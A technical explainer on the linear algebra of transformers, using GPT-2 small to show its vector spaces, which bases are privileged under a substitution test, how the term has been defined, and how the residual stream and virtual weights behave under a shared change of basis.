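# The Vector Spaces of a Transformer and Their Privileged Bases

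## The parts of a transformer and the linear algebra needed to describe them

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, and nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. Such a model takes text and returns the probability that each item in a fixed vocabulary comes next. To compute these probabilities, it converts the text to lists of numbers, multiplies the lists by large tables of numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes some of them through simple nonlinear functions. Training adjusts the weights gradually until the predictions are good, and nobody decides beforehand what any one number in a list will represent.

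In linear algebra terms, each list describes a vector, and the weights are maps between vector spaces. A transformer has only a few kinds of vector space, and they differ in whether their individual coordinates mean anything. One has an axis for every vocabulary item. In another, an engineer could replace all the axes and adjust the neighbouring weights to match without changing the model's answers. A space has a privileged basis when the operations on it single out a particular set of axes. The distinction matters most in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes, because it affects whether inspecting coordinates one at a time is a sensible way to start.

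OpenAI's GPT-2 small, from 2019, is a convenient example. It is tiny by today's standards, but it has all the usual parts and its weights are public. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, gives it a vocabulary of 50,257 items, a maximum input of 1,024 positions, 12 layers, and 768-number vectors that carry information between layers. According to the tutorial *Building GPT-2 from scratch*, each layer has 3,072 neurons and 12 attention heads (units that move information between places in the text), each working in 64 dimensions.

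### Vectors, coordinates and matrices

A vector space is a collection of objects that we can add together and multiply by numbers. Arrows on a sheet of paper, all starting from the same point, form a two-dimensional vector space. To describe an arrow in numbers, we need a basis, which here means two arrows that do not lie on one line. Let e1 be a step of one centimetre to the right and e2 a step of one centimetre up. The arrow v that ends three centimetres to the right and one up is then 3e1 + 1e2, so its coordinates are (3, 1). If we instead choose the diagonal arrows b1 = e1 + e2 and b2 = e1 − e2 as the basis, then v = 2b1 + 1b2, and its coordinates are (2, 1). Changing the basis changes the coordinates but not the arrow, so "the first coordinate of v" has no meaning until someone has named the basis. This is easy to forget with neural networks, since a computer stores only the coordinates.

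A linear map f takes vectors to vectors and respects sums and multiples, which means that f(u + v) = f(u) + f(v) and f(cv) = c f(v) for any number c. Given a basis for each space, the map can be written as a matrix whose columns are the coordinates of the outputs for the basis vectors. The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 1) sends e1 to (2, 1) and e2 to (0, 1), so it sends 3e1 + e2 to 3(2, 1) + (0, 1) = (6, 4). The two spaces may differ in dimension. For example, a matrix with 64 rows and 768 columns turns 768 numbers into 64. The rule "replace negative coordinates by zero" is not linear. It sends (1, −1) to (1, 0) and (−1, 1) to (0, 1), and these outputs add up to (1, 1), but it sends the sum of the inputs, (0, 0), to (0, 0).

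The rank of a matrix is the dimension of the set of its outputs. The matrix above has rank 2 because its outputs fill the plane. A matrix with both rows equal to (1, 1) has rank 1 because it sends (x, y) to (x + y, x + y), which always lies on the same diagonal line. It also sends (1, −1) to zero, and no later step can recover what such a matrix discards. A matrix is invertible if another matrix can undo its effect. For instance, doubling all horizontal distances is invertible because halving them restores the original.

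Rotations are invertible too, and they preserve lengths and angles. A quarter turn anticlockwise has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and sends v = (3, 1) to (−1, 3). It also preserves the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. For example, (3, 1) · (1, 2) = 5, and after the turn (−1, 3) · (−2, 1) = 5. A rotation R satisfies RᵀR = I, where Rᵀ is the transpose (rows and columns exchanged) and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. A matrix with this property is called orthogonal. Orthogonal matrices include reflections as well, but writers on transformers generally say "rotation" for both. The numbers (−1, 3) are the coordinates of v after a quarter turn anticlockwise, but they are also the coordinates of the original v on axes that have made a quarter turn clockwise.

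The order in which successive matrices are written is a matter of convention. If vectors are columns, the matrix that acts first stands next to the vector, so W_U W_E t means "apply W_E to t, then apply W_U". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses this order, as do the formulas below, with sizes given as rows × columns. Much of the literature uses the opposite order. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, warn students that a standard primer on transformer language models treats vectors as rows and multiplies on the right. Software also varies. In TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, a widely used interpretability tool, each head's key matrix for GPT-2 small is 768 × 64, whereas it would be 64 × 768 in Elhage and colleagues' convention.

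### From text to a prediction

Before the network runs, the tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. Radford and colleagues built GPT-2's vocabulary by byte pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly adds frequent combinations as new items. In Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, "Hello world" becomes 15496 and 995, while the same text with a space in front becomes 18435 and 995, because "Hello" with a leading space is a separate vocabulary item. The numbers are only labels, so it doesn't matter that 18435 is larger than 15496.

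For the network, the token "Hello" is a one-hot vector t, with 50,257 coordinates, of which the one labelled 15496 is 1 and all others are 0. The embedding matrix W_E (768 × 50,257) maps it to a vector of 768 numbers. Multiplying a matrix by a one-hot vector just picks out one column, so in code the embedding is a table lookup, as Made of Bugs' *Transformers for software engineers* explains. GPT-2 then adds a second vector that depends only on where the token stands. According to *Simply reverse engineering GPT2 small layer 0 part 1*, training sets these position vectors too, one for each of the 1,024 places. With W_P (768 × 1,024) for the matrix that holds them and p_i for the one-hot vector of place i, the starting point at position i is

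x_i = W_E t_i + W_P p_i.

This vector is the first state of the residual stream, the running sum to which every later layer adds its output. Each position has its own residual stream, so "Hello world" has two.

Each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron", an older name for a plain neural network). thomwolf (2019), in *GPT-2 PyTorch block module*, has the whole arrangement in a few lines of code, which amount to

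x ← x + attention(norm(x))

x ← x + MLP(norm(x)).

Here "norm" is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers from each of them, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. It acts on the copy that enters a layer and does not change the running sum. Radford and colleagues adopted this "pre-norm" design for GPT-2, replacing the arrangement used in the earlier GPT.

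Each head in an attention layer first computes three vectors of 64 numbers at every position: a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i. Here x_i is the normalised copy, and all three matrices are 64 × 768. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j, divided by √64 = 8, gives a score for how much position i should take from position j. GPT-2 is a decoder-only model, which means it predicts text from left to right and j cannot come after i. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These weights, A_ij, make up the attention pattern A. The head then computes the weighted sum r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j and maps it back to 768 numbers with W_O (768 × 64).

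In "Hello world", the first position can attend only to itself, so A_11 = 1. If a head's weights at the second position are 0.7 and 0.3, then r_2 = 0.7v_1 + 0.3v_2, and some information about "Hello" moves to the position of "world". Attention is the only step in the network that moves information between positions.

Queries and keys affect the result only through the score, which before the division by 8 is x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat the product W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K as a single matrix, and likewise W_OV = W_O W_V. Both products are 768 × 768 but have rank at most 64, because they pass through a 64-dimensional space. A head can therefore move at most 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions from one position to another. The layer adds the outputs of its 12 heads. Textbooks usually stack the 12 vectors r_i into one column of 768 numbers and multiply it by one large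 matrix, which Elhage and colleagues show gives the same sum.

The MLP layer treats each position separately. It computes W_out GELU(W_in x_i), where W_in is 3,072 × 768 and W_out is 768 × 3,072. The activation function, GELU, smoothly approximates the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It acts independently on each of the 3,072 numbers in W_in x_i, and each number belongs to one neuron. A neuron takes the dot product of x_i with its own row of W_in, applies GELU, multiplies its own column of W_out by the result, and adds that to the output. Made of Bugs stresses how trivial each neuron is on its own. Any complexity in an MLP layer comes from the sum of thousands of them.

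After 24 such additions, the model normalises the residual stream one last time, and the unembedding matrix W_U (50,257 × 768) maps the result to one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary item. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For "Hello world", the logits at the second position predict the next token. GPT-2 saves parameters by using the transpose of the embedding matrix as the unembedding matrix, W_U = W_Eᵀ, but many other models use separate matrices.

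Interpretability researchers commonly say that a layer "reads" from the residual stream and "writes" to it. Reading means applying a matrix such as W_V or W_in to the stream, and writing means adding the output of W_O or W_out to it. The terms come from a December 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who said that most of their mathematical observations were not new. Dong and colleagues, for example, had already decomposed attention networks into sums over paths through the layers. Elhage and colleagues saw their contribution as applying this way of thinking to reverse-engineering.

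### The spaces and the maps between them

The matrices in this walk-through connect five kinds of space. Each attention head has two spaces of its own, one for its queries and keys and one for its values, because the head takes dot products of queries with keys but never combines queries directly with values.

| Space | What an axis stands for | Dimension in GPT-2 small | Matrices that lead in | Matrices that lead out |
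|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token space | a vocabulary item | 50,257 | W_U | W_E |
| Feature space | nothing the architecture specifies | 768 | W_E, W_P, W_O, W_out | W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_in, W_U |
| Position space | a place in the text | up to 1,024 | A (from position space to itself) | A, W_P |
| Head space: query-key | nothing the architecture specifies | 64 | W_Q, W_K | none; dot products yield the scores behind A |
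| Head space: value | nothing the architecture specifies | 64 | W_V | W_O |
| Neuron space | a neuron | 3,072 | W_in | W_out |

The model has one token space, one feature space, one position space and 12 neuron spaces. Each of its 144 heads has two head spaces, for a total of 288. All information passing between heads, neurons and vocabulary goes through the feature space, which has far fewer dimensions than the neuron space of any one layer.

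For an input of full length, the residual stream is a 768 × 1,024 grid of numbers. Each column is a vector in feature space that gives the state at one position, and each row is a vector in position space that records how one coordinate varies along the text. The attention pattern mixes columns, while every other matrix in the table either acts on each column separately or, like the embeddings, supplies a column.

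### Which steps are linear

Most of the steps are linear: the embedding, the projections into and out of heads and neurons, the additions to the residual stream, and the unembedding. Many of GPT-2's projections add a constant vector, called a bias, so they are not strictly linear. Elhage and colleagues make these projections linear by giving the vectors an extra coordinate that is always 1, so that the bias becomes another column of the matrix.

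Three kinds of step are not linear. Layer normalisation occurs 25 times in GPT-2 small, twice in each layer and once at the end. Doubling its input leaves its output almost unchanged, whereas a linear map would double it. GELU, in the 12 MLP layers, sends 2 to about 1.95 and −2 to about −0.05, whereas a linear map would give outputs that are negatives of each other. Softmax, which every head uses and which also produces the final probabilities, sends (0, 0) to (½, ½), although a linear map always sends zero to zero.

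Attention is nonlinear partly because of the softmax and partly because the scores multiply one part of the residual stream by another, so doubling the vectors that enter a head quadruples its scores. Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record all the attention patterns, then runs again with the patterns frozen at those values. On the second run, each head is a linear map. If we ignore normalisation, the logits of an attention-only model are then a linear function of the one-hot tokens. Freezing the attention patterns does not make an MLP layer linear, because the layer applies a GELU between W_in and W_out.

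## What it means for a basis to be privileged

An MLP applies a GELU between W_in and W_out, while an attention head only takes a weighted sum over positions between W_V and W_O. The basis of the head's value space can therefore be changed without affecting the head's output, as long as W_V and W_O are adjusted to match. Most changes of basis in the MLP's hidden space would alter the output even with matching adjustments to W_in and W_out, because the GELU acts on each coordinate separately.

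### The substitution test

Suppose a hidden vector v = W_in x passes through an operation f and then through W_out, so the output is W_out f(W_in x). If we replace W_in by M W_in, where M is an invertible matrix, the hidden vector becomes Mv, which describes v on different axes. If we can then adjust the weights after f so that the output stays exactly the same for every input, neither set of axes is privileged over the other.

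When f is the identity, every invertible M leaves the output unchanged, because W_out M⁻¹ M W_in = W_out W_in. Suppose the hidden layer is two-dimensional, W_in has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and W_out is the single row (4, 2). The input x = (1, 2) gives the hidden vector v = (1, 3) and the output 4·1 + 2·3 = 10. Let M have rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), so that M⁻¹ has rows (½, −½) and (0, 1). The new input matrix M W_in has rows (3, 1) and (1, 1), and the new output matrix W_out M⁻¹ is (2, 0). The same input gives the hidden vector (5, 3) and the output 2·5 + 0·3 = 10. Both networks compute 6x₁ + 2x₂ for any input (x₁, x₂).

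The second hidden coordinate is 3 in both networks, but it contributes 6 to the output of the first and nothing to the output of the second. So a coordinate's contribution to the output also depends on the axes, as does the length of the hidden vector, which changes from √10 to √34. Some properties don't depend on the axes. For example, doubling the input doubles the hidden vector in both networks.

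When ReLU, which replaces negative coordinates with zero, is between the two matrices, the original network sends the hidden vectors (0, 0) and (1, −3) to the outputs 0 and 4. M sends these vectors to (0, 0) and (−1, −3), and ReLU turns both into (0, 0). A matrix cannot send one vector to two different outputs, so no later matrix can recover the original outputs after M is applied.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, give the general condition for functions that act on each coordinate separately. M passes if there is an invertible matrix B such that f(Mv) = B f(v) for every v, because we can then replace W_out with W_out B⁻¹, whatever W_out was. B need not equal M. For example, if f squares each coordinate, doubling a coordinate before f quadruples it afterwards, so the corresponding column of W_out must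 be divided by four.

The matrices that pass form a group. If M₁ and M₂ pass, so does their product, because f(M₁M₂v) = B₁ f(M₂v) = B₁B₂ f(v). The identity also passes, as does the inverse of any matrix that passes. A statement about hidden vectors is about the model, and not just about someone's choice of axes, only if it stays true under every M in the group.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the wider theory of weight symmetries. In its strictest definition, a symmetry is a group of changes g to the weights θ that leave the network's output unchanged, so that F(g·θ, x) = F(θ, x) for all weights and all inputs. Its linear example adds biases to the one above, so M multiplies both W_in and its bias, and M⁻¹ multiplies W_out. A larger network inherits the symmetries of its parts. But when several layers add their outputs into one space, as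 in the residual stream, the substitution works if every layer uses the same M, since Ma + Mb = M(a + b), and generally fails if the layers use different ones.

The definition covers all inputs and all weights, and both requirements matter. For a single input, Zhao and colleagues give a construction that compensates for any invertible M, provided f never outputs the zero vector. This is possible because, for any two nonzero vectors, some matrix maps the first to the second. A test on one input would therefore make every basis look arbitrary. Similarly, particular weights can allow substitutions that the architecture does not guarantee. A single neuron ReLU(ax + b) outputs zero for every x when (a, b) is (0, 0), and also when it is (0, −1), although no rescaling turns one setting into the other. The group for an architecture is thus a guaranteed minimum, and a given trained model may permit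 somewhat more. For networks that use the S-shaped function tanh, the survey reports proofs that the known list of permutations and sign flips is complete under certain conditions.

Retraining does not necessarily repair a failed substitution. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested this with a small image classifier that had reached 92% accuracy. They applied a random rotation just before a layer's nonlinearity, froze that layer, retrained everything after it, and then moved on to the next layer. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and error increased about as much as when they left the same layers untrained at random weights. Godfrey and colleagues had earlier found, in a similar network, that accuracy recovered much better after applying random members of ReLU's own group than after random rotations.

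### What each group leaves meaningful

Different operations permit different groups. Six of them cover the spaces of a transformer:

| Permitted matrices M | What is meaningful in the space | Typical source |
|---|---|---|
| All invertible matrices | Only linear relations, such as whether one vector is the sum of two others | No operation between the two matrices |
| Rotations and reflections | Lengths and angles too | RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root-mean-square of its coordinates |
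| Rotations and reflections that fix one vector | One direction too | LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean |
| Scale-rotations within fixed planes | The planes | Rotary position encoding, which turns queries and keys by angles that depend on position |
| Permutations with rescaling | The axes, up to order and scale | ReLU |
| Permutations alone | The axes and their scale, up to order | GELU |

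In the strict sense, a basis is privileged if every permitted matrix sends each axis of the basis to an axis of the basis. Permutation matrices, which reorder the coordinates, do this, with or without rescaling. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (1, 0) sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (2, 0). A rotation by 45 degrees does not, because it sends (1, 0) to about (0.71, 0.71), which lies on no axis. ReLU and GELU both privilege a basis in this sense. Godfrey and colleagues prove that ReLU's group consists of exactly those matrices that map the positive half-axes onto one another, so someone who knew only the group could work out where the axes were.

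Some spaces fall between these cases and complete freedom to choose a basis. LayerNorm singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which is not a coordinate axis, and still allows many rotations around it. Rotary encoding singles out planes but no axes within them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives the exact group of allowed transformations when each plane turns at its own frequency. In that case, an engineer may rotate and rescale each plane independently of the others. If two planes share a frequency, the group is larger because the engineer can also mix them.

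*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) points out that RMSNorm also cancels any positive factor common to all coordinates. In the RMSNorm entry, M may therefore be a rotation times such a factor, so strictly speaking only ratios of lengths are meaningful.

The group also depends on which weights the engineer may change. In most models RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, or gain. An engineer who merges the gains into the neighbouring matrices can then use every rotation. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) keeps the gains as separate parameters and shows that if they differ between every pair of coordinates, the only rotations and reflections left are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs. Merging the gains does not change what the model computes, so the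 larger group is the better guide to the computation. The restriction to the smaller group comes from how the model is stored.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar grading to align the weights of separately trained models, including GPT-2 models. The four classes are permutations, "semi-permutations", orthogonal matrices and invertible matrices. Semi-permutations cover cases such as splitting one ReLU neuron into two that carry 30% and 70% of its value. The paper lists tanh under permutations alone, but Zhao and colleagues note that tanh also permits sign flips, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

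The six groups in the table are not nested, unlike the classes of Theus and colleagues, each of which contains the one before. Doubling a single coordinate passes the test for a ReLU but fails it for RMSNorm, because it changes the ratios of lengths. This matters when one space feeds several operations, because M must then pass the test for all of them. If a space fed both a ReLU and an RMSNorm, M could only permute the axes and rescale them all by the same factor.

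### Singled-out axes, aligned activations and interpretable axes

We can work out mathematically, before any training, whether the architecture singles out axes, but we have to measure whether a trained model's activations line up with them. Whether the axes are interpretable, meaning that a person can say what each coordinate responds to, is a third question. People discussing "neurons" can easily confuse these claims, but none of them entails another.

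The architecture influences where activations go. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) separated the privileged axes from the stored coordinates by building networks that apply their activation function along other directions. One network with 24 neurons, trained to reproduce images of handwritten digits, applied tanh along 48 chosen directions. Bird then swept a narrow cone through the space and counted the activations inside it. After training, the count rose and fell in step with the 48 directions. The untrained network showed no such pattern, and activations did not gather around the stored coordinates in any network where other directions were privileged. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) compares two activation functions that behave almost identically, except that only one has special directions, and also traces the clustering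 to the activation function. Bird's experiments used small image models, so they establish a mechanism but don't show how strong it is in a language model.

A layer can also have privileged axes without pushing features towards them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to pass synthetic features through a narrow ReLU layer. When the layer had biases, training made them all positive, which kept the neurons in the range where ReLU leaves its input unchanged. The layer was therefore linear on the training data. Its axes are still privileged by the substitution test, which covers every possible input, but its behaviour on that data does not push features towards them.

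Alignment can also occur without architectural privilege. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) trained a transformer with normalisation modified so that any rotation of the residual stream would pass the test. A few coordinates still took on extreme values, which they tentatively attribute to the Adam optimiser. These coordinates are also an example of alignment without interpretability, since the experiments explain why the outliers might lie on axes but don't show what they represent.

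Privileged axes in language models usually aren't interpretable either. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 produced short explanations that captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, or 1.7%. This count is for a larger model than GPT-2 small, which has 36,864 neurons. The figure may be too low because GPT-4 is an old model and the explanations had to be short, but it is far below what we would expect if each neuron had one meaning.

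The toy models of 2022 suggest that one reason is superposition, the storing of more features than a space has dimensions, which a privileged basis does not prevent. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when the features were often active. As the features became rarer, the neurons came to represent several each.

Finally, an axis can be interpretable even if neither the architecture nor training has singled it out. For example, in a space of word vectors where every invertible M passes, we can choose the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" as the first axis, so that the first coordinate tracks gender.

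Godfrey and colleagues found something similar in trained image classifiers. They used network dissection, which counts how many units in a layer match concepts from a fixed list, and repeated the count after rotating the layer's axes. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the share of interpretable units fell as the axes rotated away from the neurons. When they removed the ReLU from the outputs of the residual blocks and retrained the network, the share stayed level under rotation. It rose in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function at that point. Some coordinates in these two networks matched concepts, but random directions matched them at least as often. Both networks had far fewer interpretable units in any basis than the ordinary ResNet-50, so the lack of a privileged basis did not make every direction as interpretable as a ResNet-50 neuron.

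Even where axes are privileged, separate training runs may use them differently. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting points, matched their neurons as well as possible, and measured the correlation between matched neurons. The correlation hardly changed as they widened the networks up to 32-fold, and for most widths it was lower between two trained networks than between two untrained ones.

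### How the term has been used

Much of the confusion comes from the definitions. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues wrote that a privileged basis occurs when some aspect of the architecture "encourages neural network features to align with basis dimensions", which describes a tendency during training. They listed tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations as the only vectors in a transformer with privileged bases, and the residual stream, queries, keys and values as having none. But they excluded the residual stream because one could rotate it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. That does not by itself settle whether training will align features with the basis dimensions.

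*Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues, first explains a non-privileged basis through a substitution. Applying a random invertible matrix M to a word embedding and M⁻¹ to the weights that follow gives an identical model. A basis is privileged when something in the architecture, such as an activation function, breaks this symmetry, "potentially encouraging" features to align with the basis. The paper adds that alignment is not guaranteed, and that a privileged basis is only a minimal condition for asking meaningfully whether a neuron is interpretable.

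The same work also names L1 regularisation as a second way to create a privileged basis. L1 regularisation adds to the training loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the hidden coordinates. For the hidden vector (1, 0) the sum is 1. After a 45-degree rotation the vector is about (0.71, 0.71) and the sum is 1.41, so the penalty favours features that lie on axes. But the penalty is not part of the finished network, so if the hidden layer is linear, every rotation still leaves the output unchanged. The basis is therefore privileged only in the sense that training encourages features to align with it, since substitution is still possible.

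The 2023 paper changes the meaning again. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah take "no privileged basis" to mean that there is no reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to have any particular meaning or significant property, because one could transform the stream by any full-rank matrix. This allows more transformations than the rotations of 2021, and it holds only if we ignore normalisation. They in effect acknowledge this when they later test LayerNorm as a possible cause of the privileged basis. They also use the term for something they measure, treating a kurtosis above 3 as a sign of a privileged basis. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are more common. On that usage, the residual stream of their modified transformer has a privileged basis even though every rotation passes the test.

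Other researchers use the term more broadly. Brown and colleagues use it to ask whether the features represented by individual neurons are significant, or whether information exists only at the level of the population. Bird applies it to any set of directions around which a function treats the space unevenly. Such a set can contain more directions than the space has dimensions, as with the 48 directions for 24 neurons, and then it is not a basis in the ordinary sense of linear algebra.

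The term "privileged basis" is clearest when reserved for axes that the substitution test shows to be irreplaceable. Axes that stand out only in a trained model's activations can be called "training-made axes". These include the extreme coordinates in the modified transformer and any axes that an L1 penalty produces in a linear layer, both of which occur in spaces without a privileged basis.

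## Feature space: the residual stream that all layers share

No layer of a transformer applies an activation function to the residual stream itself. Elhage and colleagues note that this is unusual, since even ResNets, the most similar networks in wide use, have activation functions on their residual stream or wherever a layer reads from it.

### A sum of everything written so far

Consider one position in the text. Let e be the sum of its token and position vectors, and let a_l and m_l be the outputs of the attention layer and the MLP layer in layer l. After GPT-2 small's 12 layers, the stream at that position is

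x = e + a_1 + m_1 + a_2 + m_2 + … + a_12 + m_12.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same formula for a model of any depth. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls this structure critical because it lets researchers treat features in the stream as linear combinations of earlier outputs.

Each of the 25 terms is itself a sum. Each a_l is the sum of 12 head outputs, and each m_l is the sum of 3,072 columns of W_out, each multiplied by one neuron's activation. Ignoring biases, the final stream is therefore the sum of a token vector, a position vector, 144 head outputs and 36,864 neuron outputs.

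The residual stream holds only the sum of everything written to it. If a head writes (1, 0) and a neuron writes (2, 2), the stream contains (3, 2), but it would contain the same vector if they had written (3, 0) and (0, 2). *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes early features as still present in the sum but no longer "individually addressable". Layer 30, for example, can only apply its own matrices to the total and has no separate access to the output of layer 3.

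Those matrices determine which directions a layer responds to. A GPT-2 small head has three reading matrices with 64 rows each, so at least 576 of the stream's 768 dimensions have no effect on its queries, keys or values except through normalisation. Its output lies in a 64-dimensional subspace. Two heads can therefore use separate parts of the stream and hardly interact.

A layer's output stays in the residual stream unless a later layer adds its negative. For example, a ReLU neuron with input weights (1, 0) and output weights (−1, 0) changes the stream from (3, 2) to (0, 2). Elhage and colleagues found hints that trained models contain components that erase information this way. Some neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, and some attention heads attend mainly to the current token and write roughly the negative of what they read. These components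 might erase information only in certain contexts, so the evidence that they manage the stream as a kind of memory is at most suggestive.

### Virtual weights

Suppose an early MLP layer adds W_out¹ g to the stream, where g is the vector of its neurons' activations, and a later MLP layer applies W_in² to the stream. Because W_in² is linear, the result includes W_in² W_out¹ g, however many layers lie in between. Elhage and colleagues call the matrix W_in² W_out¹ the virtual weights between the two layers. The model doesn't store this matrix, but its entries give the direct effect of each early neuron on the input of each later one.

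In a miniature example, feature space has two dimensions, the early layer has three neurons and the later layer has two. The columns of W_out¹ are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the rows of W_in² are (2, −1) and (1, 1). Multiplying them gives

W_in² W_out¹ = a matrix with rows (2, −1, 1) and (1, 1, 2).

The −1 means the second early neuron inhibits the first later neuron. If the early activations are (1, 0, 2), the early layer writes (1, 0) + 2(1, 1) = (3, 2) to the stream. The later layer then computes 2·3 − 2 = 4 and 3 + 2 = 5. Applying the virtual weights directly to the early activations gives the same values, 2·1 + 1·2 = 4 and 1·1 + 2·2 = 5.

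The construction works for any pair of components. Multiplying a later head's W_Q by an earlier head's W_O gives the direct effect of the earlier head's output on the later head's queries. The product W_U W_E connects the current token directly to the prediction, and Elhage and colleagues find that it often captures word pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". When a path moves information between positions, the attention weight A_ij scales its effect.

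Normalisation complicates this slightly, because each layer reads a normalised copy of the stream. Most of layer normalisation is a fixed linear map and a constant, which we can merge into the reading matrix. The remaining step is division by a single number that varies from position to position. Virtual weights into a given layer are therefore correct up to a shared factor, but paths that pass through different layers are harder to compare.

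### One change of basis for the whole model

With normalisation left out, feature space passes the substitution test for every invertible matrix M. An engineer multiplies every matrix that writes to the stream by M on the left, and every matrix that reads from it by M⁻¹ on the right:

W_E, W_P, W_O, W_out → M W_E, M W_P, M W_O, M W_out

W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_in, W_U → W_Q M⁻¹, W_K M⁻¹, W_V M⁻¹, W_in M⁻¹, W_U M⁻¹.

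Any bias that a layer adds to the stream is also multiplied by M. The stream now starts at Me instead of e. If the stream contains Mx when a layer reads it, the layer computes W_in M⁻¹ M x = W_in x, as before, so its neurons take their old values. The layer then writes M times its old output o, and the sum is Mx + Mo = M(x + o). The same reasoning applies to each later layer and finally to W_U, where the logits are W_U M⁻¹ M x = W_U x.

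In the miniature example, let M have rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). The three neurons now write (2, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 1), and the later layer reads with the rows (1, −2) and (½, ½). All five vectors have changed, but the virtual weights still have the rows (2, −1, 1) and (1, 1, 2). Virtual weights between neurons therefore describe the model itself, whereas individual entries of W_in or W_out depend partly on the choice of axes. The entries of W_OV also depend on the axes, since W_OV becomes M W_OV M⁻¹.

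GPT-2 stores a single matrix for both W_E and W_U = W_Eᵀ. Unless M is a rotation or reflection, the new embedding and unembedding matrices are no longer transposes of each other and need to be stored separately, though the model's outputs stay the same.

The change-of-basis matrix M must be the same at every layer because each layer adds its output to the stream. Suppose the stream contains Mx, but one layer writes its output o with a different matrix N. Later layers can undo the change for every input only if some matrix L satisfies L(x + o) = Mx + No for all x and o. Setting o to zero gives L = M, and setting x to zero gives L = N, so M = N. In a network without skip connections, each hidden space can have its own change of basis. A transformer would need a conversion matrix on the skip connection to allow this, and the standard design does not include one.

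*The Representation Theory of Neural Networks* (2020) derives this coupling algebraically for residual networks in general. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, derives it for transformers with RMSNorm, where M must be a rotation or reflection. It also finds that the embeddings, all layers and the output matrix must share the same M.

### Models that replace the plain sum

Some recent models no longer add each output with weight 1. In attention residuals, as *Depth Memory* (2026) describes them, layer l receives

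α_l,0 v_0 + α_l,1 v_1 + … + α_l,l−1 v_l−1,

where v_0 is the embedding and the other v_i are the outputs of earlier layers. A softmax produces the weights α, so they sum to 1 and can differ from token to token. According to *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Kimi K3 uses this design. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a cheaper variant that adds outputs normally within blocks of eight layers (attention and MLP layers counted separately) and weights only the block totals. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes another approach, called hyper-connections, which widens the stream into several parallel streams and mixes them between layers.

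These designs affect virtual weights more than the choice of axes. Under attention residuals, each connection between two layers is multiplied by the factor α, so its strength depends on the text. Hyper-connections multiply each connection by the mixing weights of all the layers in between. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to models with several streams. But both designs combine whole vectors by scaling and adding them, and M(αv + βw) = αMv + βMw, so a shared M still works if the engineer also adjusts the weights that compute α and the mixing.

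*Multi-Head Attention Residuals* is an exception. It splits the coordinates into blocks and runs a separate softmax over depth for each block, so a matrix M that mixes coordinates from different blocks will generally fail the test. This privileges the division into blocks but not the individual axes within each block.

### More features than dimensions

GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons all write to a space of 768 dimensions, or 48 neurons per dimension. Halfway through the model, 18,432 neurons have written to the stream and another 18,432 have yet to read from it. The ratio of neurons to dimensions grows with the number of layers. Elhage and colleagues give the example of layer 25 in a 50-layer model, which has 100 times as many neurons before it as the stream has dimensions, and 100 times as many after it. The attention heads and the 50,257 token vectors use the same space, although in larger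 models the token vectors mostly occupy a fairly small share of the dimensions.

Neurons are not features, so these counts don't measure how many features the stream holds. They do suggest that the layers have far more to communicate than 768 separate channels could carry. The usual hypothesis is that the model stores its features in superposition, along overlapping directions.

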